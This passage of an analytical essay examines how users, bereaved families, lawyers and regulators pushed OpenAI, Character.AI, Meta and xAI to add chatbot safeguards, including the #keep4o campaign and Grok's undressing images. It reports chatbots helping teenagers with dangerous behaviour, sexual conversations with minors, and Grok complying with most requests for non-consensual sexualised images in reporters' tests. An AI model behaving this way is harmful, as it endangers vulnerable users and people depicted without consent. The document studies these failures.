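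Users in distress had won it without organising, though others did press their case. The MIT study, the embarrassment in April and newspaper reports all came within a few months of each other. OpenAI's head of safety systems presented his team's work to colleagues in June, and a bereaved family sued the company in August. The lawsuit therefore can't have started the work, though it may have speeded it up.

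But some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month, Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems. Customers could now choose a friendlier personality, and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations.

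OpenAI changed the chatbot's tone but kept the new safeguards, which it could have dropped if it had cared only about its metrics. This suggests the company was weighing severe harm, or the legal consequences of causing it, as well as popularity.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users without warning. Thousands of people protested within hours, many of them under the hashtag #keep4o on X. Altman replied on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* says the reversal came within 24 hours, while *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says it came a few days after the launch. The latter adds that Altman said the company would watch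 how many people used GPT-4o when deciding how long to keep it.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines all 1,482 English-language posts with the protest hashtag that X's search tool returned for 6 to 14 August. The posts came from 381 accounts. More than half of those accounts posted only once, while the ten busiest wrote 28% of the posts. Almost 40% of the replies in the collection went to Altman's account.

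Two researchers read every post. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it, mostly for work. Most posts fitted none of the study's categories. Some people wrote as if someone close to them had died, while others had built a business routine around the model's quirks.

Lai also searched the posts for particular words and phrases to see when grief or inconvenience turned into a claim about rights. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. In the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", the share was 51.6%. So the way OpenAI removed the model may have angered people as much as the loss itself. However, the study shows only that the two kinds of language appeared together, and 31 posts is a very small sample.

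Few of the posts mentioned moving to a competitor. Lai explains this with Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (complaining). Many users believed that their companion existed only in GPT-4o, so another company's chatbot could not replace it and they could only complain. People who boycotted ChatGPT over military work in 2026 did not have this problem, because they wanted to leave.

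### What won the restoration?

The number of people who complained is an unlikely explanation. Lai's 381 accounts are a minimum, because the study leaves out other languages, other websites and people who complained without the hashtag. It also couldn't include people who agreed but didn't post. But even if a hundred times as many people had complained, they would have been a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

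Payment better explains which users OpenAI responded to. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for subscribers, and OpenAI (2026) later credited feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users", the subscribers on its two main paid plans. Free users could grieve just as much, but they had no subscription to cancel. Cost may also explain the decision, since offering an old model to a limited number of subscribers costs less than offering it to everybody.

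It probably mattered a great deal that GPT-4o was easy to restore. OpenAI was still supplying it to software developers through its API, the connection that lets other programs use its models, so it didn't have to rebuild anything. Altman's condition also left the company free to reverse the decision later. Techzine notes that OpenAI brought back several less famous models, including o3 and GPT-4.1, after users complained. Those models inspired far less devotion, so the intensity of the #keep4o campaign can't have been essential.

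The effect of publicity is harder to assess. The protest interrupted the launch of GPT-5, when journalists were already writing about OpenAI, and it targeted a chief executive who answers people online. In Baron and Diermeier's model, even a modest threat of cancellations and bad headlines would have been enough to make OpenAI concede, because it gave up so little by doing so.

Subscribers had regained less access to GPT-4o than they thought. In September OpenAI began moving sensitive conversations to other models, whichever one the user had selected. On 27 September Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models partway through a conversation on an emotional subject. Many campaigners wanted GPT-4o for these conversations and objected strongly, but OpenAI kept the switching as a safeguard. The company had granted the campaign's easier request, to restore the model, but refused to remove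 a protection.

### Why did the second campaign fail?

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving subscribers about two weeks' notice. Altman had earlier promised "plenty of notice" of any such decision, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users*.

This time the campaign was better organised. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users of a Reddit complaints forum were planning street protests outside OpenAI's headquarters and in other cities. During a live interview with Altman, the presenter said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) described the campaign as a global coalition and accused OpenAI of a "calculated breach of trust". OpenAI retired GPT-4o on schedule.

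*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the movement from August 2025 to March 2026, using 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Posting first peaked in August and reached its highest level around the retirement in February. We can't measure the campaign's growth by comparing these totals with Lai's, because Lai included replies and only English, while Wu excluded replies and included every language. The posts received 58 million views, but that figure doesn't measure how many people supported them.

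Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's own models. Posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o most often mentioned trust and a continuing relationship (37%), followed by its style of conversation (31%), users' rights (29%) and the lack of an equal replacement (28%). Of the posts that made a demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or answer for its decisions, 42% wanted access to the model, and 21% opposed interventions such as the switching of conversations. Only about 1% asked for compensation or another specific remedy. These percentages are provisional because Wu has only partly checked the sorting of reasons, using 200 posts and one independent human coder, and has not yet checked the sorting of demands.

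A later campaign was better organised and posted more than the first but got less from OpenAI, so organisation alone does not explain how OpenAI responded.

OpenAI's stated reason was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The true number could be several times higher, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT each day. The 0.1% figure also can't be compared with the October estimates, because it measures a choice made on a given day, while they measure signs that appeared at some point in a week. Someone who used GPT-4o only on Sundays would be missing from most daily counts.

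Campaigners objected that OpenAI had helped to make the 0.1% figure small. ABP Live's *OpenAI May Kill ChatGPT-4o For Good, & Users Are Furious About It* quotes the complaint that a newer model was the default while GPT-4o was behind a paywall. The objection has some force, because if one daily user in 20 had a subscription, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could select GPT-4o. Even so, 2% is a small minority, and OpenAI now knew roughly how many customers it stood to lose from six months of data, whereas in August it had to guess.

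The possible loss was also small. If all 100,000 people paid $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would lose $24m a year, when investors valued it at about $500bn. Many would presumably have stayed. OpenAI had by then added controls for warmth and enthusiasm to its newer models, and said feedback about GPT-4o had "directly shaped" them. The campaign may deserve some credit for these controls, but the October memo about a chatbot that wasn't connecting with users gave OpenAI a separate reason to add them.

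Keeping GPT-4o may have become more expensive too. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), a machine-written summary from an intergovernmental body that tracks AI incidents, connects the retirement with eight lawsuits over the model. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention them. The company retired several other models on the same day, which suggests the decision was routine, but it would also have had reason to present the decision that way if it expected more lawsuits.

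According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company also withdrew GPT-5.1 on 11 March. GPT-5.1 was one of the two models that the campaign's feedback was supposed to have shaped. Customers who had accepted it as a substitute lost it within a month of losing GPT-4o.

Some campaigners have since changed their demand. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet also known as QbitAI, describes an October 2026 proposal that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that people could run it themselves. This would spare OpenAI the expense of running an old model, but the company would be unable to move anyone's conversation to a safer model. Some people still use GPT-4o through the API. The oldest version was due to close there on 23 October 2026, and the remaining ones may follow on 14 January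 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a post on a small technology blog.

### Was GPT-4o more empathetic?

The campaigners' central claim was that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this by sending the same scripted messages to GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and romantic attachment to a chatbot. The researchers ran each conversation five times per model, producing 2,100 replies, and an automated judge scored each reply out of 10 on six qualities.

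| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be chance. The other two rows show clearer differences. GPT-4o was more likely to overlook an emergency, but less likely to give advice that should come from a professional. In one conversation, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm confided in the chatbot. GPT-4o's average score for detecting the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. When the scripted user was having panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

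This is weak evidence that the campaigners imagined the difference. No human checked the judge's scores, and the first author owns the company that sells the judging software. Every model scored close to 9 for empathy, which leaves little room to detect a difference. The test used scripted users, who can't adapt to what a chatbot writes as real users do. It also used GPT-5-mini, which is smaller than the models that replaced GPT-4o for subscribers. The GPT-4o tested may have differed slightly from the one the campaigners missed, since Wu points out that OpenAI never published a permanent copy of the later versions used in ChatGPT.

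The finding about crises is better supported, because the clinicians who worked with OpenAI also preferred the newer model's replies to GPT-4o's in difficult conversations. Bringing GPT-4o back permanently would therefore probably have pleased the campaigners but given less protection to some users in danger. But the result on advice suggests that GPT-4o's admirers did lose something of value, though they seldom seem to have asked for it. None of Wu's categories of their reasons concerns cautious advice.

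## Who got chatbot companies to protect young people?

Teenagers harmed by a chatbot are less able to speak up than the adults who campaigned for GPT-4o's return, because they may hide the conversations and seldom know anyone else with the same experience. Juliana, a 13-year-old from Colorado, began talking to chatbots in 2023 on Character.AI, an app whose users create characters and chat with them. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that the logs on her phone included sexual conversations she had not started. Early on she had written that she would like it to stop, but a complaint typed to a chatbot doesn't necessarily reach anybody at the company. She died by suicide that November, and her family learned about the conversations only after police analysed the phone.

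Between August 2025 and January 2026, OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta all restricted what their chatbots do with minors. Bereaved parents and their lawyers, journalists, the FTC and US state attorneys general had pressed them to do so on young users' behalf. Young users are themselves a large, diffuse group. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center study in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they used chatbots daily. Olson's argument suggests that companies would hear little from such a group.

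| Date | Pressure | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | An OpenAI policy researcher finds disturbing replies about suicidal thoughts in tests | |
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI over her son's death | Character.AI announces new protections for minors |
| March 2025 | | Character.AI adds parental controls |
| April 2025 | *The Wall Street Journal* reports that Meta's chatbots hold sexual conversations with minors' accounts | Meta restricts some sexual role-play |
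| 14 August 2025 | Reuters reveals Meta's internal chatbot rules | Meta deletes the passages on romantic talk with children |
| 25 August 2025 | 44 attorneys general write to AI companies, including all three | On 29 August Meta promises to retrain its chatbots |
| 26 August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI | OpenAI promises parental controls |
| 5 September 2025 | The attorneys general of California and Delaware write to OpenAI | |
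| 11 September 2025 | The FTC demands information from seven companies, including all three | |
| 16 September 2025 | Parents testify at a Senate hearing | OpenAI announces age prediction and separate rules for teenagers |
| 29 September 2025 | | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| 13 October 2025 | California enacts a companion-chatbot law, SB 243 | On 17 October Meta promises parental controls for its AI characters |
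| 29 October 2025 | | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google settle five families' cases | OpenAI introduces age prediction; Meta suspends teenagers' access to AI characters |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | |
| August 2026 | Meta settles with states over teenagers' use of social media | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens |
| 13–14 October 2026 | Eight states and five sets of private plaintiffs sue OpenAI | |

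A news investigation, a wave of letters, a lawsuit, a federal inquiry, a Senate hearing and a state law all fell within nine weeks in 2025. Each change the companies made that autumn came soon after several of these, so the dates alone can't show which one mattered.

### Had OpenAI already planned its safeguards?

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT. The same day, OpenAI promised parental controls "soon" in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). A week later, it wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that the wider work was "already underway" and that it had begun building tools for families "earlier this year", so by its account the lawsuit did not produce the safeguards.

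Part of the account is surely right, since OpenAI could not have designed the controls in a day and its head of safety systems had presented his team's work on users in distress in June. It also had a competitor's example to follow, because Character.AI had introduced similar controls in March (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*). But the claim about when work on the family tools began comes only from OpenAI, which was defending itself against a charge of neglecting safety.

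OpenAI's plans also changed after the lawsuit. On 26 August the company wrote that it did not refer cases of self-harm to law enforcement, to respect users' privacy. Altman (2025) reversed this policy for minors on 16 September, the day Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified in the Senate. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, he wrote that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the parents and, if it could not, would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm.

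OpenAI also changed its parental controls. Its list of 2 September had no way for parents to set hours when their child can't use ChatGPT. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) described such a setting as a new control, and reported that the company had been expanding its conversations with experts, advocacy groups and policymakers.

OpenAI says it had planned to write about users in distress after its next major update, but published early because of "recent heartbreaking cases". Vaishnavi J (2025), in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, counted three posts about teenagers in two weeks in September 2025. Outside pressure probably sped up and expanded work that OpenAI had already begun.

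The lawsuit was not the only reason OpenAI introduced parental controls. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had worked closely with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and with advocacy groups including Common Sense Media. The attorneys general had the legal authority that proxies usually have. They also had unusual power over OpenAI at the time, because they could have opposed its plan to restructure its business.

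### Why did Character.AI go further?

OpenAI kept its teenage users and added safeguards. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having back-and-forth conversations with its characters, the app's main purpose.

Character.AI decided to stop minors from having open-ended chats with its chatbots a year after the first family sued. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, after a long relationship with one of the chatbots. Her lawsuit alleged that the company lacked proper safety measures and did not respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself. Character.AI announced extra protections and later added parental controls, but it kept letting minors chat until the later decision.

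During that year, a court rejected Character.AI's attempt to defeat some of the claims on free-speech grounds, so the case could go ahead, according to IBTimes UK's *Google and AI Firm Settle Contentious Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. More families sued, the FTC began its inquiry, and California passed its law. In Baron and Diermeier's terms, both the likely harm to the company from refusing and its chance of suffering that harm had increased. Character.AI's explanation mentioned only "questions that have been raised" about how teenagers use the technology, which could refer to any of these events.

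Character.AI also had relatively little business to lose from the ban. The company reported that fewer than 10% of its users had given their age as under 18, although some children lie about their age. OpenAI would probably lose more by excluding teenagers, since it promotes ChatGPT for schoolwork and pupils may later become subscribers. The severity of the risk could also explain the difference. Character.AI's product invited users to form relationships with characters, so a warning or a break reminder left the main source of risk in place.

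Ten weeks after Character.AI announced the ban, the company, its two founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others. Google was a defendant because it had rehired the founders in 2024 as part of a licensing deal reportedly worth $2.7bn. The ban can't simply have been a condition of the settlement, because Character.AI had already announced it. The companies did not publish the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the families won any further change to the product.

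### What did Meta change?

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported that, according to a leaked document, Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after the reporter asked about them.

This is better evidence of cause than most of that in the table. The rules had passed Meta's internal review, and they changed within days of a journalist's questions, before the attorneys general wrote or the FTC began its inquiry. But deleting a sentence from a private document takes almost no effort, and nobody outside Meta could check whether the chatbots then behaved differently. By the end of August, a senator had opened an investigation and 44 attorneys general had written to the industry. Meta then promised to train its chatbots to avoid romantic talk with teenagers and discussions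 with them about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders.

In January 2026 Meta announced a change that outsiders could check. It would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls, though they could still use its general assistant. The announcement came days before a trial in New Mexico, where the attorney general was suing Meta over child safety. Meta may have been preparing for the trial, or the promised controls may have been going to take longer than it had expected.

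### What does a lawsuit add to a complaint?

A company can ignore a letter but has to answer a lawsuit or risk losing by default. OpenAI denied the Raines' allegations. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it argued that Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to any harm. In August, however, the company had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

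Lawsuits also identify individual victims of a harm that companies otherwise see as a percentage. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates implied that more than a million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. Adam's father had already testified in the Senate before the company published them. Reporters and senators can tell one boy's story far more easily than they can describe a million people, and Adam's parents had a legal claim that those users did not share.

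A court can also compel a company to hand over documents. New Mexico obtained internal Meta messages that became public in January 2026. The state alleged that Meta, driven by its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, had rejected safety staff's recommendations for limits on chatbots' sexual conversations with minors. Meta replied that the state had chosen documents selectively. If the allegation is right, staff had tried and failed to persuade Meta's leaders to act well before Reuters reported the problem.

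The Raines' complaint makes a similar charge against OpenAI. Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people …”* reported the complaint's allegation that the company's own system flagged 377 of the messages in Adam's conversations. An amended version alleges that OpenAI had twice loosened its rules on conversations about suicide before he died. These claims were unproven when the family filed them, and the case was still going on in September 2026. If OpenAI's software did detect the danger, the company lacked a rule for what to do next.

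Settlements limit what the public learns from lawsuits. When Character.AI settled, the families avoided a painful trial, but the public lost the chance to see the documents a trial would have revealed. Those documents might have mattered more to other parents than continuing the case did to the plaintiffs.

Lawsuits can also put financial pressure on companies. NPR counted at least 75 against AI developers over harm from chatbots, many involving children. They came while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT for Teens with stronger guardrails, parental controls* (2026). Investors dislike liabilities that nobody can estimate, so the lawsuits may influence OpenAI before a jury decides any of them.

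Bereaved families overcame the free-rider problem partly because each had lost so much that suing alone was worthwhile. The other reason was specialist lawyers, who turned a dispersed group into something close to an organised one. The same two organisations, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law, appear in case after case. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that Tech Justice Law had helped file a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California before it added four more on 14 October 2026. A California court is handling many of these complaints together, so families who have never met share much of the legal work.

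Lawyers also choose whom to represent. A lawyer who expects a hard fight over what caused a death has reason to prefer a case with complete chat logs and a victim who had no earlier illness. Companies therefore hear most about the victims whose cases are easiest to prove, and these victims may not be typical.

State attorneys general can sue without waiting for a family to come forward. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 mainly accuse it of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, but also of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for young people and wanted rules that apply to every AI company.

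A company can usually issue a reassuring statement as a symbolic response without penalty. If the states' main argument succeeds, the company could face penalties when such a statement turns out to be false. The states' case resembles one that won $942m from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). But the coalition suing OpenAI is smaller and more partisan than the one that sued Meta in 2023. It has eight attorneys general, seven of them Republicans, whereas 42 joined the Meta litigation.

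### Who wrote the laws?

After Juliana's death, her mother, Cynthia Montoya, went to lawmakers in Colorado. As Trumbull's theory predicts, parents like her have an advantage because few companies want to argue in public against protecting children. Legislators in many states responded, and PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) described them as filling a gap that Congress had left.

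California's SB 243 became the main model. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users with suicidal thoughts. If operators know a user is a minor, they must regularly remind the user to take a break and must try to prevent sexually explicit content. People injured by a violation can sue. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children. Consumer advocates consider SB 243 friendly to the industry.

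According to NPR, technology companies played a large part in drafting many of the state bills that followed. The wording of some of those enacted in 2026 exempts most of the popular chatbots. The companies avoided looking selfish by supporting a law and shaping its definitions. A sympathetic public can force lawmakers to act on a subject, but few parents will read a definition of "companion chatbot", while a company's lobbyist has a strong reason to. Trumbull's theory explains why these laws passed, but Olson's better explains the exemptions.

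Congress moved more slowly. The House had passed a package on children's online safety by the end of June 2026, but Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that a competing Senate measure put it in doubt. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, and a committee advanced four proposals of its own, some of them covering chatbots. Senators from both parties also introduced bills specifically about chatbots. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes one that would forbid chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children. In September there was still no federal law governing AI companies.

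For most of this period, the companies changed their products voluntarily. Character.AI could let teenagers chat again wherever the law allows it, and Meta has said its suspension is temporary.

### Do the safeguards work?

Before the new controls, researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable teenagers. ChatGPT usually warned them against dangerous behaviour but then gave them detailed, personalised help with it (Ortutay, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*).

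The Center for Countering Digital Hate ran another test in October 2025. It sent the same 120 prompts about subjects such as suicide and eating disorders to GPT-4o and GPT-5, and judged 52 of GPT-4o's replies harmful and 63 of GPT-5's. This result may be compatible with the clinicians' preference for GPT-5, because the clinicians looked at how the models treated people in distress, while the Center's prompts asked for harmful material. GPT-5 could be better at comforting troubled users but worse at refusing harmful requests. The Center also used the API, which lacks some of the protections in ChatGPT.

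ChatGPT's parental controls work only if either the parent or the teenager sends an invitation and the other accepts, as Reuters' *OpenAI launches parental controls in ChatGPT* (2025) explained. A teenager can later unlink the account, though the parent then receives a notice. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, got round the controls in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account, which any teenager could do. When he tested the alerts with a conversation about suicide, the parent's warning took about a day to arrive. We can't tell from one journalist's test how often the system fails.

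The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, allege that OpenAI's alert system failed their son in 2026, seven months after the parental controls became available. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their claim that on 30 March he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that nobody alerted them in the 23 days before he died. OpenAI sends these alerts only to parents who have linked their accounts. If the allegation is true, the fault could lie in how the system detects risk or in a design that protects only children whose parents sign up.

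ChatGPT for Teens, launched in August 2026, partly addresses this. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* explains that OpenAI automatically places users in the restricted version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. Parents still have to link accounts to receive alerts.

Automatic placement depends on guessing ages correctly. Suppose 100,000 of a million users are under 18 and the system is right about 95% of people in each age group. It would miss 5,000 teenagers and wrongly restrict 45,000 adults. OpenAI says it will choose the restricted version when it is unsure, which would catch more teenagers but also restrict more adults. Those adults will notice and complain, and can prove their age, while the teenagers the system misses have no reason to tell anyone. Over time, complaints and user metrics could therefore push the company towards a looser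 system, unless somebody outside it measures how many teenagers get through.

### Did adults get the same protection?

Altman was open about treating teenagers and adults differently. He put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, while OpenAI's internal phrase for its approach to adults was "Treat our adult users like adults". ChatGPT would help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide, but would not discuss suicide with a teenager, even in fiction.

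Adults benefited from the changes to the default model, and from OpenAI's decision to move sensitive conversations to models that follow safety rules more consistently. But they waited much longer for a way to alert someone close to them than parents waited for parental controls. OpenAI raised the possibility of the adult feature on 26 August 2025, in the same post that promised parental controls, which arrived 34 days later. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) still described the adult feature as coming "soon". OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 7 May, 254 days after the first post.

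The gap fits the idea that OpenAI worked fastest for the group with the strongest advocates, but other differences may also explain it. OpenAI had promised parental controls while only considering the feature for adults, and it said it had started work earlier on the tools for families. Alerting a friend about an adult's private conversations also raises harder questions than alerting a parent about a child's.

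Adults had lawyers too. On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law's predecessor filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died, the Associated Press reported. Other lawsuits followed, including one from a Californian with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. But adults mostly lacked the second set of proxies. The Senate bills and ChatGPT's strictest rules concern minors, and the states' lawsuits, though they cover adults too, emphasise the danger to children.

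Some of that difference is reasonable. Many adults would resent a chatbot that reported on them, and the #keep4o campaigners objected even to OpenAI switching models mid-conversation. But a person's risk doesn't fall sharply at 18. A 17-year-old in crisis automatically gets the stricter chatbot, and a parent may get an alert. A year later, an alert goes out only if the same person has nominated a contact, and a user who believes that only ChatGPT understands them may not see the need to.

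## Do companies protect people only where a regulator can reach them?

OpenAI's strictest automatic protections end when a user turns 18. Other companies limit protections by country, and those limits are useful evidence about why companies act. A fake nude harms the woman in it whether or not her country bans making one, and newspapers can report on it in either case. If a company blocks such images only where they are illegal, neither the severity of the harm nor bad publicity can fully explain why it blocks them in some countries and not others.

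The opposite inference is weaker, because a company that changes its product everywhere may still be answering a single regulator.

### How Grok came to undress people

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now called SpaceXAI. People can use it on its own website and app, in a chat window on Musk's social network X, or by tagging the @Grok account, which replies in public. In May 2025, about a month after the account gained the ability to edit images, reports appeared that users were asking it to undress women in photographs. That summer xAI introduced an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026).

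The surge came after 23 December, when xAI began adding an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation under Canada's privacy law, gives the fullest timeline. X and xAI told the commissioner they learned on 28 December that people were using Grok to make sexual images without consent.

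Nobody knows how many images Grok made. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that it made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children, while news reports put the total for roughly the same period at 1.8 million. The commissioner took no position on the number. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined images Grok produced in the last week of December. It found that 53% showed people in "minimal attire" and that 81% of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. About 2% of the images showed people who looked 18 or younger, as judged by another AI model.

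The people in these images are an almost pure example of a dispersed affected group. The victims ranged from OnlyFans performers to a deputy prime minister, according to Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). A few were well placed to complain, but most had no public platform.

### Which restrictions stopped at a border?

Governments reacted within days of the first wave of news stories. French ministers reported the images to prosecutors on 2 January 2026. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and demanded an explanation by 9 January, according to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026). xAI introduced its first technical restrictions on 8 January. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same on 11 January. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney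 general opened another on 14 January. Late that day, X announced wider restrictions.

The table draws on the Canadian findings, on X's announcement as DW quoted it, and on an October 2026 update from Ofcom.

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | @Grok stops answering requests for sexualised images of identifiable people | No country limit reported |
| 8 January | Only paying subscribers can generate images through @Grok | No country limit reported |
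| 14 January | @Grok stops editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing | All users |
| 14 January | Grok on X stops generating pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing | Only where such images are illegal |
| 14 January | xAI extends its first block from @Grok to the chat window on X and the separate app and website | All users |
| By June | Non-paying users lose the main image generator on the separate app and website | No country limit reported |
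| By October | The separate app and website block pornographic images | UK internet addresses |
| By October | Grok's companion chatbots stop holding sexually explicit conversations | UK users |

Some press coverage conflated the January measures. Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, reported that the ban on editing photographs applied only where such editing was illegal. X's announcement attached that condition to the measure on generating new images, not to the ban on editing existing ones. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* makes the same distinction.

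Most of the outcry was about users altering real photographs, and X announced a worldwide block on this. Publicity or the severity of the harm could explain that response as well as the law could. But if X was acting on severity, it had no reason to limit its other block to places "where it's illegal". Musk accused the British government of wanting an excuse for censorship, so X may have considered the images in the second block legitimate and restricted them only where it had to. X also didn't name the countries, which makes its promise hard for outsiders to check.

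A block of this kind depends on where the person making the image is, and the person pictured may live somewhere else. Suppose a man in a country without a relevant law asks Grok for a picture of a woman from Manchester in her underwear. British law doesn't stop him from making it, because he isn't in Britain. X may have to keep people in Britain from seeing the picture if it is illegal there, but his friends can still pass it around. Mann notes that the UK's Online Safety Act protects people in the UK and does not require platforms to restrict what people see in other countries.

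The restrictions on pornography are the clearest case of a protection limited to one country. xAI introduced them after talks with Ofcom, to keep British children from seeing pornography on Grok. Children in other countries face the same risk. xAI had already built the filter, so extending it would have taken little engineering work, but the company might have lost adult customers.

But Ofcom's legal powers do not fully explain xAI's behaviour. Ofcom had said in January that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on Grok's separate app and website, because of gaps in how the Act covers chatbots. xAI still restricted images of real people there after Ofcom approached it. By then, Ofcom was dealing with X, the prime minister had spoken of keeping "all options" on the table, and Parliament could have closed the gap. Egorov and Harstad's model predicts that companies will make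 voluntary changes of this kind to avoid a stricter rule.

### Did the restrictions work?

X's restrictions worked better in public than in private. AI Forensics found that the share of sampled images showing people in minimal attire had dropped from more than half to nearly 10% by 13–14 January. X announced its country-limited block only at the end of that period, so the block can't explain much of the drop. The restrictions of 8 January are a better explanation, though some users may have lost interest.

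Grok continued to produce sexualized images in private chats. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a test by nine Reuters reporters in the US and the UK. They gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked it to put the people in sexual or humiliating poses, often adding that the person had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In 17 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told it that they would use the image to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, it complied with 29 of 43 requests. The fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance in samples of this size.

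We can't tell from the test whether the country-limited block worked, because the published results combine the British and American requests. The reporters also did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which Grok may have refused more often.

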